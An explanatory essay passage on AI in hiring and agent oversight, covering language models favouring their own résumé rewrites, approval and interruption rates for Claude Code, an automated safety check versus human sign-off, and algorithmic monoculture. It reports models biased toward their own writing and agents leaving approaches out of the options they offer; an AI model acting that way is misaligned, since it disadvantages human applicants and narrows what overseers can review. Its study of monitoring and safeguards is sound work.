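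### When a model ranks its own writing

Many job applicants now use language models to polish their résumés, and employers use similar models to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied what happens when both sides use the same model. Several models produced their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, and the models were then used to evaluate résumés.

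The models tended to favour their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. By the researchers' measure, this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. When models compared their own versions with those of other models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference.

The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. If an applicant with a human-written résumé had a 10% chance, one who used the employer's model would have a 12.3% to 16% chance. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

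No employer would deliberately reward applicants for choosing the same software. But a recruiter who sees ten well-written résumés has no reason to suspect that this happened, since the evidence is in the applications she didn't see. Her own choice may not correct the problem either, because people in the hiring experiment with biased AI mostly chose the applicants the AI recommended.

Someone with rule-level control can reduce the bias fairly easily. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance. They also tried a majority vote that included smaller models, which are worse at recognising their own writing. These changes reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17% to 63%, depending on the model and method.

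Most of these models date from 2024, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and found that none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A model that favoured its own work on such tasks could choose it over better human work, which would be worse than favouring one of two equally good résumés.

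An agent can also write the shortlist. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stopped work and returned to the user. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches it had proposed. The user can choose freely among these but may never learn about an approach the agent left out, whereas in organ allocation the patients below the cut-off are still in the records somewhere.

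### How often people approve an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings asked the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 3% rejection rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading.

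Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. In each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The company then gave the same commands to its automated check.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
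| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. The human sign-off would therefore have added less than one percentage point, and perhaps nothing if testers had relaxed because they knew about the check. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

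The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its product needs fewer interruptions. It reports a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But most users chose between the two modes themselves, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

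Users were much less passive about plans. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Some of these rejections were probably just requests for a revision, and a flawed plan is easier to recognise than a harmful command among dozens of routine ones. Still, a plan lets a user see what the agent intends to achieve and reject it if she wants something else. Employers who want human judgment to count should probably ask for it at that stage, rather than 50 times during the work.

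Experienced users had already moved away from approving each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Part of the increase in interruptions is unsurprising, because users who have switched off approval requests can stop a bad action only by interrupting.

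Users interrupted mostly for practical reasons. Like surgeons who decline a damaged liver, they were usually correcting the work rather than disputing its purpose. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users interrupted to change what they wanted in only 5% of cases.

Among businesses and other developers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, 73% of agents' actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, which are harder to follow. A Claude model made these classifications, and it couldn't see any review that took place outside the software.

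These figures describe one company's customers, and software development accounted for nearly half of the actions in that last group. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, that passes final approval of certain actions to a separate reviewer agent.

### One model advising many people

Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which shortlists 30% of applicants like her. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3%. If all ten use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 70%. She makes three shortlists on average in both cases, but with the shared model she makes either all ten or none.

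Katherine Screws got her intestine transplant because a second hospital made different decisions from the first. A job applicant has no such alternative if every employer screens with the same model.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno discuss this risk under the name "algorithmic monoculture". They warn that a model's built-in preferences could make many people's decisions more alike than their own values are. In the kidney dilemmas, for example, language models gave far more uniform answers than people did. They also cite experiments in which people using generative AI produced better or more original work individually, but less varied work as a group.

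How far this happens in practice is uncertain. Employers write different instructions, some people distrust AI advice, and competing models can disagree. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also point out that most studies measure whether people consult AI or say they would, not whether they follow it in important decisions.

Uniformity is sometimes acceptable. A national organ allocation formula applies one set of priorities to everyone so that similar patients get similar treatment, and people chose those priorities for that purpose through a public process. Nobody chose a language model's preferences about job applicants in this way, and the recruiters who use the model may not know what those preferences are.

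### Borrowing safeguards from transplantation

An employer can publish the instructions it gives a model, but these leave most of the weighing to the model. It could instead publish weights estimated with invented applicants, as in the hotel study. That study required more than 60,000 model responses, which software can collect without waiting for real outcomes, and its results held across nine wordings of the request. OPTN used its old lung rules for years before it learned their weights, but an employer could estimate a model's weights before rejecting anyone. However, a test measures only the features its designers think to vary, so a test of degrees and experience would have missed the preference for AI-written résumés.

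**Sampling below the cut-off** is a safeguard that carries over well when the options already exist. Suppose the recruiter would have shortlisted 20 of the 390 applicants that the model rejected. If she reads 20 rejected applications chosen at random, which takes an hour at three minutes each, she has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of those applicants. Over ten similar vacancies she would find about ten, perhaps enough to notice that most had written their own résumés. The sample would help few applicants, but it could reveal a flaw in the ranking.

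When an agent writes the options itself, the user has no rejected options to sample. She could instead write down her own approach before reading the agent's options, or ask a different model for alternatives and see what the agent left out.

**Appeals.** Someone can appeal a decision only if they know it went against them. A rejected job applicant usually knows, but Baig and colleagues note that a hotel can't see which recommendations it failed to win or how the assistant treated its competitors. The appeal also has to go to someone who can judge differently. If the employer runs the same model again, the model may well repeat the same bias.

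The number of decisions is a harder problem. Britain's liver appeals panel hears about 15 cases a year, while Anthropic sampled 998,481 agent actions for a single study. About 8,000 of those actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, and the sample was a small part of the total.

Human reviewers therefore have to focus on selected cases. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Whoever defines "sensitive" decides which actions a person sees, so that definition needs as much scrutiny as the cut-off on a shortlist.

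Transplant agencies review their formulas every few years, but a developer can replace a model much sooner, and the new version may rank the same applicants differently. Reviews should therefore follow each change of model rather than a fixed schedule. Like the unit that revised the British liver score, an employer could keep a fixed set of past cases, run each new version on it, and examine everyone whose rank changed sharply.

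Such tests can show that the criteria have changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is acceptable. For American transplant scores, OPTN's board makes that decision after consulting the public. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find no established framework for governing the influence that a few AI developers have over many people's values.

Developers make deliberate choices about human control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a design decision, separate from its capability. When Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval with an automated check in August 2026, it published its evidence and let users switch back. But the company made this decision itself, and people who don't use the product but are affected by an agent's actions had no vote on it.

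An organisation that needs a public rule could use the language model only to extract facts, such as years of relevant experience, and rank applicants with a formula that people have debated. The organisation would lose some of the model's ability to recognise an unusual but promising career, but applicants could see the weights and object to them, and the ranking rule would stay the same when the developer released a new model.
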